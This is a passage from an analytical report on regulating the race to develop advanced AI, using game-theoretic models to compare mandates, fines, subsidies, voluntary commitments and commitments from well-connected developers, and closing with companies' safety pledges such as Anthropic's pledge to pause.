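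### Rivals beyond the regulator's reach

A mandate can bind a developer that has no office in the country. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three state laws to work as a national standard, because developers of the most capable models will offer them in those states as well as elsewhere. The EU AI Act also applies to companies based outside the EU that place a model on its market.

The threat of losing that market works well in a late race. In an early race it is as weak as the threat of detection, because an unsafe developer would give up the market rather than slow down. A government can therefore expect foreign companies to obey its product rules, but not to give up speed in a race for a decisive capability.

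A strict rule for domestic developers alone then resembles the threshold that covers one of two racers, and the foreign developer wins the prize. This is the usual objection to acting alone, and it is correct under these payoffs. However, the payoffs leave out any harm to the careful country from a disaster caused by the foreign developer. If that harm is large enough, restraint can be in a country's own interest.

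Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how large it has to be. Two states compete for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all economically valuable tasks. Each state either pauses to make development as safe as possible or races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both sides. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − a, where a is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs each side C.

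A state prefers to pause, provided that its rival pauses, when

C > (a × q / d) × (1 − e^(−d/σ)) − 1.

It prefers to pause even though its rival races when

C > ((1 − d) × a × q / d) × (e^(d/σ) − 1) − 1.

Here d is the danger from racing (15%), q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty. With two equal states, a winner-takes-all prize (a = 1) and σ = 0.1, the first condition holds when C is above 1.6 and the second when C is above 8.9.

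If C is 4, between those two values, the expected payoffs to a state are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| **State races** | 0.20 | −0.18 |

Each state does best by matching the other. Two states that trust each other can both pause without either wanting to break away, but a state that expects its rival to race will race as well. Below 1.6 racing is better whatever the rival does, and above 8.9 pausing is. The same formulas show how the two thresholds depend on the race:

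| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses, when C is above | Pauses even if the rival races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, a = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (a = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Capability gap of 0.15: the leader | 0 | 2.6 |
| Capability gap of 0.15: the laggard | 3.2 | 15.1 |

Restraint by one side is therefore most plausible for a state with a clear lead, which has room to be careful and has the most to lose from a disaster because it would otherwise probably win. The danger is that the laggard takes advantage of this restraint. With a gap of 0.15 and C between 2.6 and 3.2, the leader pauses and the laggard races, and neither would gain by changing its choice.

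Uncertainty (σ) has the largest effect in the table. It changes the decisiveness of the race. σ is the inverse of the decisiveness measure that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one side always builds it. A state should be more willing to act alone in restraining its developers if it believes that luck and unforeseen ideas will decide the race.

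The word "moratorium" in the paper's subtitle can also mislead, because the option resembles a mandate for perfect safety more than a prohibition. In the formulas, two states that pause still have an equal chance of a safe win, whereas nobody would win under a lasting ban. No mandate achieves perfect safety, but the formulas can handle a weaker one. For equal states, if precautions cut the danger from 15% to 5% instead of to zero, the level of C at which a state benefits from taking them alone falls from 8.9 to 6.3, because it gives up less speed. The level at which both benefit from taking them together rises from 1.6 to 2.0. A government acting without its rival thus has more reason to adopt moderate precautions than to stop its developers altogether.

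Nobody can measure C, and the two governments may hold different views of it, which the model does not allow for. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly regard loss of control as a serious harm, though they acknowledge that competition still dominates. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments founded in 2023 and 2024. Such evidence shows concern, but a government can fund a safety institute and still want to win. The paper by Roussel and colleagues is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

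The rival's intentions matter as much as the payoffs. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the first column of the payoff table applies, and by racing, the United States would turn a careful rival into a reckless one. They also warn that the United States might lose the race and that fear of a sudden shift in power might start a war, two dangers the formulas leave out. They recommend that the United States take safety measures both on its own and with China. If they have misjudged China, the second column applies, and restraint by one side would be a mistake at C = 4.

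*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of how rivals respond. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the industry's resources, they put a larger part into speed, and the risk of ruin rises. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe.

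The University of Chicago Harris School (2026), where two of the three economists work, explains that in this model, if a company can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down as well. All of them may end up better off. A national mandate could make the commitment credible, because a company cannot quietly drop a legal duty when a rival gets close. But in the early race of Han and colleagues, a developer can only be fast or slow, so an unsafe developer faces the same choice however careful the others are. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether a real developer can slow down a little and still have a chance of winning.

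The economists also find that limiting resources, such as computing power, can backfire. When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources may improve safety, because they do not spend all of the addition on speed. An expensive mandate could therefore backfire too. If a company pays for compliance from the budget that also funds its safety research, paperwork could displace the research that the mandate is meant to encourage. But if compliance costs drive small firms out, the risk in this model falls, because fewer competitors remain. Critics object to mandates because of this effect on start-ups, but it could make the race safer, though it would also concentrate the market.

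### Innovation lost and harm avoided

The most quoted cost figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. It estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, calculated from the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, of which the group counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. It is very weak evidence of what a rule for only the handful of companies that train the largest models would cost.

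The objection to a patchwork of state laws is stronger. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate at which the group's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. Such conflicts cost money without making anyone safer, and small companies may leave a state to avoid them. This objection supports having one set of rules, but it does not support having none. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator behind the Utah bill, defended state laws as experiments Congress could learn from, and opposed a three-year freeze on them because the technology changes too fast.

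Opponents of regulation also point to products that are never built because of a rule. The Cato Institute (2025) counts more than 800 AI laws proposed in the United States since 2022 and contrasts this with the lighter approach to the early internet, though it accepts that not all regulation halts innovation. Unbuilt products are a real loss, but they are hard to count. In Han's models, this loss appears as over-regulation in the innovation zone.

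The argument that having no mandates is worse rests mostly on theory. In the early dilemma zone, every developer would earn more under a common rule, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe firms racing towards a goal even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. This could explain why some executives invest billions in AI while asking for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves them of the pressure to cut corners. Executives may also favour a rule because it mainly burdens smaller rivals, so their requests do not prove that the rule is good.

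Both sides tend to argue about a stronger mandate than the American states have passed. In the worked example, enforced safety makes a race take one and a half times as long. Publishing a framework, reporting incidents and admitting an auditor once a year will slow a company far less, unless its framework commits it to demanding tests. Rules this light cannot reduce innovation much, but they also let developers keep most of the advantage of cutting corners on safety.

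Direct evidence will come slowly, because California's law has applied for less than a year and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. Comparing the two states will not reveal much, since the same companies sell the same AI systems in both. The audit reports may be more useful. If auditors find that developers regularly skip the tests they promised, the case for enforcement will depend less on theoretical models.

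## Rewarding safety and penalising its neglect

When an inspector catches an unsafe developer in an early race, the developer loses a round of market income but can still win the prize. To change its behaviour, an incentive has to affect who wins the prize or how much of it an unsafe winner keeps. A government can try this by charging developers for neglecting precautions, or paying them for taking precautions, and letting each developer decide. Unlike a mandate, this lets developers pay the charge and go ahead when the risk is low and speed is valuable.

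### Sanctions and rewards between rivals

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) adds two kinds of developer to the early-race model. A punisher works safely and slows down a rival after that rival's unsafe round, losing some of its own speed in the process. A rewarder also works safely and speeds up a rival that did the same, but it too loses some speed. Punishing could mean reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate, and rewarding could mean sharing knowledge or staff.

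If both sides lose the same amount of speed x, the unsafe developer still wins, but it has to wait longer for the prize. The race takes r = (W − x)/(s − x) rounds, and copying favours the punisher over the unsafe developer when

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

With W = 100 and s = 1.5, this gives:

| Speed both sides lose | Rounds until the unsafe developer wins | Copying favours the punisher above a risk of |
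|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.4 | 986 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | Never wins | 0.33 |

In the last row nobody finishes, and punishers spread wherever safety is better for the group. Han and colleagues conclude that strong punishment can help even when it sets back the punisher as much as the offender. This conclusion depends on measuring earnings per round, because a delayed winner still collects the whole prize. If finishing first matters more than finishing soon, a delay will not deter an unsafe developer that stays ahead.

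Punishment that slows the punisher much less than the offender can change who finishes first. Suppose it takes 1.0 from the offender's speed and 0.3 from the punisher's. The punisher then moves at 0.7 and the offender at 0.5, so the punisher wins in about 142 rounds. It earns 70 per round, more than the 50 it would get by sharing the prize with a safe rival. Copying now favours the punisher at any disaster risk, even zero, so safety also spreads in the innovation zone, where two unsafe developers would earn more than two safe ones. This over-regulation also occurred in the simulations when punishment was effective and slowed the punisher little.

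Punishers also have trouble lasting, because when nobody is unsafe they earn the same as always-safe developers, who can replace them by chance. In the dilemma zone, unsafe developers then take over from the always-safe ones, and the cycle starts again if the risk is high enough for punishers to spread. A public authority can keep punishing throughout because it does not compete in the race.

Rewards work only if they add more speed than they cost. If a rewarder gives a safe rival extra speed g and gives up speed k, copying favours it over an unsafe developer when

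p_r > 1 − (1 + g − k)/(3s).

With g = 3 and k = 1.5, two rewarders each move at 2.5 steps per round, faster than unsafe developers, and the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44. But an always-safe developer accepts the help, gives none back and wins the prize. Always-safe developers so replace the rewarders, and in the dilemma zone unsafe developers then replace the always-safe ones. Punishment reduced unsafe work in that zone at least as much as rewards did, except when rewards greatly slowed the giver and were also very effective.

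Rewards did no harm in the innovation zone. Han and colleagues therefore recommend them when the risk is unknown, and sanctions when it is clearly high. This advice is less reliable for a government. Peer rewards are harmless at low risk because the rewarders soon disappear, whereas a government can keep paying for safety every year. A large enough subsidy would make safety spread in the innovation zone, as would a large enough fine.

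### Punishing only broken promises

A sanction would be easier to design if the regulator did not need to know the risk. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes such a sanction. Before a race, two developers can agree to work safely. The agreement holds only if both sign, and a developer that then works unsafely faces a sanction from its rival or an outside institution. A developer that declines to sign can go as fast as it likes without being sanctioned.

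The model includes open risk-takers, which decline to sign a promise to work safely, and cheats, which sign it and then break it. Some safe developers never sign. Others sign and keep their word, but work unsafely if their rival declines to sign. Some of these signers also punish cheats.

Signing works mainly because signatories refuse to be the only safe party. An open risk-taker can't take the whole prize from a signatory that matches its speed, so each earns what two unsafe developers earn. Two signatories earn more than that when the disaster risk is above the group threshold, which is one third in the earlier example. Developers copy whichever group earns more, so copying favours signing above that threshold and open risk-taking below it, without anyone having to measure the risk.

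In the simulations, open risk-takers dominated at low risks, signatories that punish cheats dominated in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe developers that never sign dominated at higher risks. The sanction from the example above, which takes 1.0 from the offender and 0.3 from the punisher, caused over-regulation in much of the innovation zone when it applied to all unsafe work, but not when it applied only to broken promises. When a sanction took as much from the punisher as from the cheat, some cheats survived, but there was still less unsafe work in the dilemma zone than without agreements.

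An institution produced similar results by reducing a cheating developer's speed by 0.5 or 1.0. At s = 1.5, a cheating developer is 0.5 faster than its safe partner, so the sanction must reduce its speed by more than 0.5 to stop it from winning. This loss of speed is a more useful target for a regulator than a sum of money, although someone still has to detect the cheating.

The scheme can harm people outside the race. When one developer declines an agreement, its rival drops precautions too, so both become unsafe. If the rival kept its precautions on principle, the refuser would win the prize and others would copy it. Han and colleagues study agreements between pairs and leave larger ones to future work. In a group of ten, one refusal might free the other nine to drop precautions. The freedom to decline also protects innovation based only on its value to developers. If a disaster would harm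 the public, declining becomes undesirable at a risk below one third, but developers will keep declining until the risk reaches one third.

### How large a penalty would have to be

A fine reduces what an unsafe developer keeps without changing how fast developers work. In the early-race example with a disaster risk of 0.6, an unsafe developer's per-round earnings against a safe rival and against an unsafe one add up to 91.1, compared with 52.8 for a safe developer. The gap of 38.3 covers two pairings, so an expected charge of about 19.1 per round on unsafe work closes it. Any higher charge makes developers more likely to copy safe behaviour than unsafe behaviour. The middle column below gives the corresponding charge for other risks, and the last column gives the charge at which a developer earns more by being safe whatever its rival does.

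| Disaster risk | Copying favours safety above a charge of | Safety is better against either rival above a charge of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76.1 | 85.1 |
| 0.2 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| 0.33 | 49.5 | 49.8 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 36.5 |
| 0.6 | 19.1 | 28.8 |
| 0.7 | 7.8 | 21.2 |

A charge of 50 is enough throughout the dilemma zone and loses its effect almost exactly where the zone ends. At a risk of 0.1, unsafe developers pay the 50 and still do better than safe ones. This is not a coincidence of the chosen numbers. The charge equals B/(2W), the share of the prize per round that a safe developer loses when an unsafe rival beats it. If market income and safety costs are negligible, copying with this charge favours safety when

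1/2 > (1 − p_r) × s × (1 + 1/2) − 2 × 1/2, or p_r > 1 − 1/s.

This is the group threshold whatever the speed advantage. In a two-developer race, a regulator could therefore set the charge without knowing the disaster risk or the speed advantage, but would still need to know the size of the prize and the length of the race.

A charge of 20 is less effective, even at a risk of 0.6. Against a safe rival, a developer would earn more by being safe (51) than unsafe (40.5), but against an unsafe rival it would earn more by being unsafe (10.6) than safe (1.8). Each developer would do best by matching the other, so an industry that was already unsafe might take a long time to change. The necessary charge also rises with the number of rivals. At the same risk, stopping one developer from becoming unsafe when all its rivals are safe takes a charge of about 10 with one rival and about 40 with four, because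 the unsafe developer no longer has to share the prize with any of them.

These charges are averages over all unsafe rounds. If inspectors detect half of those rounds, the fine for each detected round must double, from 19 to about 38 or from 50 to 100. An unsafe developer finishes in 67 rounds, so its expected fines would total about 13% of the prize at the lower rate and 33% at the higher. For the hypothetical $1 trillion prize used earlier, that is $130 billion or $330 billion. The American laws cap fines at $1 million to $3 million per violation, and the EU's limit of 3% of turnover comes to $15 billion for a company with annual sales of $500 billion.

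Few developers could pay such sums, especially after a disaster. If the risk of disaster is 0.6 and a disaster would ruin the developer before the fines fall due, it would pay them in only 40% of cases, so the necessary charge rises from 19 to 48. A regulator would have to collect the fines during the race or take security in advance. If it could do neither, it would do better to make the developer repeat the neglected work and so lose the lead.

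The same charge of 50 would be grossly disproportionate in a late race, where a developer earns about 1 per round. Late-race developers already tend towards safety when half of all unsafe work is detected, so the charge would hardly improve their conduct. The fine for one detected lapse would be 100, or about a hundred rounds of income. If inspectors wrongly accused safe developers in 1% of rounds, the fines would take all of their income on average, compared with 2% in the early race.

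A fine that takes a share of the prize avoids this problem. Suppose an unsafe winner can expect to lose two thirds of its prize. If we ignore market income, copying again favours safety when the risk is above 1 − 1/s, however long the race lasts. In a late race the prize is small compared with market income, and so is the fine. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know in advance how large the prize is or when the race will end. But it has to establish after the race whether the winner worked safely, and it must catch unsafe winners at least two thirds of the time even if it confiscates the whole prize. It must also be able to collect the fine from a company that may be foreign or may by then control a decisive capability. A fine for each round is easier to enforce, but the regulator needs a better estimate of the timeline to set it.

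### Paying for safety instead

A subsidy of 50 per round for safe work has the same effect on copying as a charge of 50 on unsafe work, because copying depends on the difference in earnings. But the two affect a government's budget very differently, and the table shows what it would collect or pay over a whole race between two developers.

| | Charge of 50 on unsafe work | Subsidy of 50 for safe work |
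|---|---|---|
| Early race, both developers safe | 0 | Pays 10,000, as much as the prize |
| Early race, both unsafe at a risk of 0.1 | Collects about 6,700 | 0 |
| Late race, both developers safe | 0 | Pays 100 million |

A fine that works costs the government only the inspections, while a subsidy that works has to be paid for as long as developers comply. Weak detection increases this difference in cost. If an unsafe developer can claim the subsidy and inspectors catch it only half the time, the payment has to double to 100 per round, and every honest developer receives it, so the early race would cost the government twice the prize.

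The fine and the subsidy also place the cost of a mistake on different parties. If the risk turns out to be low, the fine takes most of an unsafe developer's earnings (50 of 68.9 per round at a risk of 0.1), although the government could return the money. The subsidy costs nothing then because nobody claims it. If the race turns out to be long, taxpayers bear the cost of the subsidy, so a government unsure of the timeline should cap the total amount and set an end date. Subsidies have an advantage when competitors are foreign, because a government can pay a developer it has no power to fine.

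A government could also pay for safety research directly, but developers may respond to safer technology by going faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies this in a hypothetical race between three laboratories, each choosing how much of its computing power to use to make models more capable. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Following a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the race takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. These figures are assumptions that define the scenario, not estimates.

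If every laboratory had to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 54%, and the laboratories would raise the share spent on capability research from 50% to the remaining 75%. If safety research instead became 25% more productive, the probability would fall to 63% at an unchanged pace of development, but only to 66% in the race, because the laboratories would speed up. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster development cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. Subsidies for safety research would still be worthwhile in this model, but they would achieve more alongside a limit on capability research.

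The returns to extra computing power for safety diminish too. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest grows with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety. Under these assumptions, a laboratory that raises this share from 5% to 20% learns about safety only one and a half times as fast.

A subsidy should also account for where the extra computing power comes from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research in a single regulated laboratory. If it comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates, but people lose some services. Taking it from capability research delays those capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but also delays the benefits of the finished technology.

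The best source of computing power for extra safety research depends on how much of the laboratory's total customers could use once the capability work is done. If that share is above about 64%, the computing power should come from customers, and if it is lower, some should also come from capability research. Gan notes that in the 2026 accounts of one leading laboratory, at least 73% of computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, which would make capability research the better source. A laboratory in a race has an incentive to take computing power from customers instead, because slower capability research may lose it the prize. If given a grant without conditions, it would therefore probably do that and leave capability research untouched, or spend the money on safety work it had planned anyway.

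Early spending on safety protects more than late spending because safety knowledge reduces the danger of every later system. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, about two months' worth, and the laboratory uses the freed computing power mainly at the start, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. In a milder scenario it falls from 25% to 14%. These results leave out the response of rivals, which the model represents as a deadline. They also assume that the regulator can tell safety research from capability research. Gan acknowledges that this is hard, and some safety work makes models more capable.

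### How people responded to higher risk

All these calculations assume that a developer takes more care when it stands to lose more from neglect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports the most direct test so far of whether people behave that way. Its races lasted nine rounds on average. A safe round paid 1 if the rival was also safe and 0.6 if not, while an unsafe round paid 2.4 or 2 respectively. The winner received 100, or 50 in a tie, but could lose everything in a setback. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%.

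From these rules it is possible to calculate what a player could expect from always making the same choice:

| Maximum risk | Safe against a safe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5.4 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% cuts an always-unsafe player's expected earnings by three quarters. But in the preregistered comparison, players made unsafe choices almost exactly as often, on average, at both levels. The researchers added the 10% version later to test their model's prediction that differences would be larger at low risk.

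In the exploratory analysis, unsafe choices were linked instead to the rival's behaviour. When the two players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Participants who started with an unsafe choice were also more likely to make unsafe choices later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both participants had played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out the participant's opening choice. After a participant's own unsafe round, a larger lead went with slightly more unsafe play, so leaders who had got ahead by taking risks did not clearly become careful.

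For a regulator, the largest gap is that the study varied only the risk and kept the competition the same. The researchers recommend reducing competitive pressure, but they could not observe what happens when it falls. They also caution that the links with past choices do not establish causes, since each choice reflects everything that went before it. Unlike a possible setback at the end of a race, a fine can arrive after the next round, and a rival can see it, which might weaken the tendency to answer one unsafe move with another. The setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a real disaster may harm everyone.

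Companies have lawyers and boards that may calculate expected losses more carefully than people playing a short game online. They also have investors who watch the competition closely. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with language models and found that different models followed different patterns. But a model could recall the rules well and still track the race poorly, so the results provide little evidence about real developers.

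### Raising the cost of risk or easing the pressure

Fines, liability and compulsory insurance raise the cost of taking risks. The alternative is to make losing less painful, for instance by sharing the winner's profits. A developer that falls behind then has less reason to drop precautions. The experiment supports this approach only indirectly. Gan's model of the three laboratories allows a comparison because it separates two reasons for moving fast.

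One is that each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates, since a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. The other is that arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the prize. A laboratory therefore accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard, the monthly danger added up over the race, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly discount rate, the rate at which rewards lose value when delayed. κ is the advantage from each month of lead, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, 7.5 points of which come from the contest for the prize. Under a shared rule that maximised the laboratories' joint gains, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough to justify the delay.

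| | Computing power for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary race | 50% | 75% |
| Each laboratory bears all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| One common rule for all | 0.06% | 6% |

In this scenario, ending the contest closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule, and full responsibility for the danger closes 61%. If full-speed development carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, the gap is smaller, and full responsibility closes more of it (80%) than ending the contest does (69%). Neither approach is always better in the model, so a regulator that does not know how dangerous the race is has a reason to use both.

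A bankrupt laboratory cannot pay for a catastrophe, and no government can make an early lead worthless, but partial measures still have a large effect in the model. Cutting the prize by two thirds lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and halving the advantage from each month of lead lowers it by about as much. These results depend heavily on the assumption that laboratories would spend half of their computing power on capability research, which Gan used to fit the strength of the contest.

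The two approaches can support each other. In the earlier race model, if a safe runner-up keeps a quarter of the prize, a charge of 25 per round rather than 50 is enough across the whole dilemma zone. Two safe developers tie in this model, so no consolation payment would be due while both complied. In reality somebody always finishes second, so either the winner or the government would have to pay.

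The effect of helping the runner-up depends on the form of the help. A share of the profits makes second place more tolerable without changing anyone's speed. Free computing power or access to a leader's methods would help a laggard catch up, and the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu and their colleagues suggest that this can be dangerous, because close rivals may take more risks than distant ones. Payments that support additional competitors also have a drawback, since a fourth laboratory in Gan's model raises the hurdle for accepting a month's delay from 8.3% to 10.6%.

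If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, the race would end, because none could get ahead and each would choose the pace of the common rule. Gan presents this as an ideal case. In practice, laboratories publish with a delay and keep some research private, which restores part of the advantage, and foreign rivals could use whatever they publish. An agreement among companies to limit their research might also end the race, but it would raise questions of competition law, so a government would probably have to authorise it.

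## Securing commitments from the most connected developers

A mandate, a fine or a subsidy has to reach every serious competitor. A regulator with less power could try to persuade a few influential developers to work safely whatever their rivals do, and count on the others to follow. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this on their scale-free networks of 1,000 developers, in which a few hubs have far more links than the rest.

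### Committing the hubs first

The simulations begin with the usual random mix of safe and unsafe developers, except that the best-connected one is a "safety zealot", which is permanently safe and never copies anyone, though its neighbours can copy it. Cimpeanu and colleagues then make the next best-connected developer a zealot, and continue until the top tenth are zealots. By a standard formula for Barabási-Albert networks, only about 14 of the 1,000 developers have enough links to count as hubs, and the hundredth best-connected has about seven links.

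They did this for an early and a late race. For each race, they used two levels of disaster risk, one where safety is better for the developers and one where speed is better. The earnings in the table follow from their payoff formulas.

| Race | Disaster risk | Earnings per round if both are safe | Earnings per round if both are unsafe | Effect of committing the best-connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
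| Early | 0.5 | 51 | 38 | Unsafe work falls sharply, then levels off |
| Early | 0.1 | 51 | 69 | Unsafe work falls gradually |
| Late | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | One commitment usually makes everyone safe |
| Late | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.16 | One commitment usually makes everyone safe |

In the early race with a risk of 0.5, most of the improvement came from committing the hubs. Committing the best-connected of the other developers helped less, and further commitments added little. At a risk of 0.1, most of the developers that were free to choose kept developing quickly.

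The payoffs suggest why committed hubs can convert the other hubs at a risk of 0.5 but not at 0.1. Small developers follow safe and unsafe hubs alike, so the outcome depends on which hubs earn more. At a risk of 0.5, a safe hub with 50 links earns 2,550 per round once all its neighbours have copied it, while an unsafe hub in the same position earns about 1,910. At a risk of 0.1, the unsafe hub earns about 3,440, so it has no incentive to become safe.

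In the late race, committing only the developer at the largest hub to safety, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make all developers safe. Cimpeanu and colleagues set the detection probability at 0.6 for these runs, so a safe developer often picks up the customers of an unsafe rival. A safe hub with 50 unsafe neighbours earns 102 per round, while an unsafe hub with the same neighbours earns only 58 at a risk of 0.1, so even other hubs copy the committed one.

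The same commitment is therefore harmful in the last row of the table, where it reduces the developers' earnings by about 13%. That loss again depends on the model's very expensive precautions. If nobody detected unsafe work, the safe hub would earn 30 and the unsafe one 90, and one commitment would probably achieve much less.

### What a regulator still has to know

Cimpeanu and colleagues recommend this approach to a regulator that knows neither the timeline nor the network, because securing commitments from a small, well-connected minority eased the race in nearly all the cases they tried. Their advice is partly right about the timeline. In an early race, the approach brings a large benefit when the risk is substantial and sacrifices little innovation when the risk is small. But if a regulator secures commitments from a dozen hubs because the race might be early, and the race turns out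 to be late, it will have committed far more developers than it takes to stifle risk-taking.

The claim is weaker when the ties between developers are unknown. Cimpeanu and colleagues repeated the early-race simulation, this time starting with the best-connected developers outside the hubs and leaving the largest hubs until last. The sharp improvement at the start disappeared. A regulator that picks the wrong companies may put a lot of effort into securing commitments that hardly affect other developers.

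There may also be no hubs to find. In a well-mixed population, making a tenth of the developers permanently safe had very little effect on the rest. The payoffs of the early race show what share would be needed if all the others were unsafe:

| Disaster risk | Share of committed developers above which the others earn more by being safe |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or 0.6 | No share is enough |
| 0.7 | 79% |
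| 0.8 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 14% |

The few companies that develop the most capable general models nearly all compete with one another. In such an industry, companies that commit to safety influence the others most when developers already have strong reasons to be careful. At a risk of 0.6, the last unsafe company among ten would still earn more by staying unsafe after the other nine had committed. At 0.9, two committed companies out of ten could be enough to get an unsafe industry to change.

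Even on a scale-free network, a safe hub surrounded by unsafe developers earns too little for them to copy it, whether or not it has committed to safety. But at a risk of 0.5, two safe neighbours are enough for a committed hub with 50 links to earn more than an unsafe neighbour with three links (188 compared with about 152). Several committed hubs that compete with each other can be each other's first safe neighbours.

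In the model, a committed developer also never reconsiders, even though at a risk of 0.5 it earns 1.8 per round instead of 38 when it faces an unsafe rival, a loss of 95%. A real company has shareholders, and its managers can drop the commitment. A government could try to compensate the company for its losses, but this may have little influence on other developers. Cimpeanu and colleagues gave a small number of committed hubs either extra speed or so much money that every neighbour would copy them. Each measure improved the outcome only slightly and did not make up for having too few committed developers.

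### Rivals that respond instead of copying

When its rival slows down, a laboratory might ask what the rival will do next rather than how much the rival earns. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

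A firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both keep pace with safety knowledge, profits grow only at g × (α − β), but there is no danger. Two firms that are level with each other and with safety knowledge therefore do better by pacing together when

λ > (1 − g) × (α − β),

where λ is the disaster risk per year from racing, expressed as a constant rate. If racing made profits grow by 4% a year and safety knowledge advanced at half of full speed, to use invented numbers, pacing would be better above a risk of 2% a year.

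The firms will not necessarily choose pacing over racing. At low risks, only racing can last. At intermediate risks either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other, and at high risks only pacing can. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms both favour pacing.

In the pacing pattern, when one firm is ahead, it stops at a chosen distance beyond safety knowledge and waits while the other firm races until it catches up. A laggard that speeds up after the leader pauses may therefore be acting as it would if restraint were working. To tell, a regulator would have to see what the laggard does after it catches up. The danger continues during the pause because the leader's system is still ahead of safety knowledge.

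Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in this model. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A commitment to let outsiders inspect unreleased models could therefore help even if it slowed nobody directly, provided rivals learned enough from the inspections to trust one another.

### What companies promised in 2026

#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

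Anthropic's history shows how a commitment can lapse. In March 2023 the company announced plans to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *has anthropic already made the externally legible* (2024). In October 2024 it promised to delay releasing any model that came close to certain dangerous abilities, such as giving significant help with a biological weapon, until it had contained the risk.

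Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* reports that promise along with a warning from Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research. He said that without hard constraints, a company can easily persuade itself that it has to cut its tests a little short to stay in the race. In February 2026, less than three years after first announcing it, Anthropic removed its unconditional pledge to pause, the promise that came closest to the model's permanent commitment.

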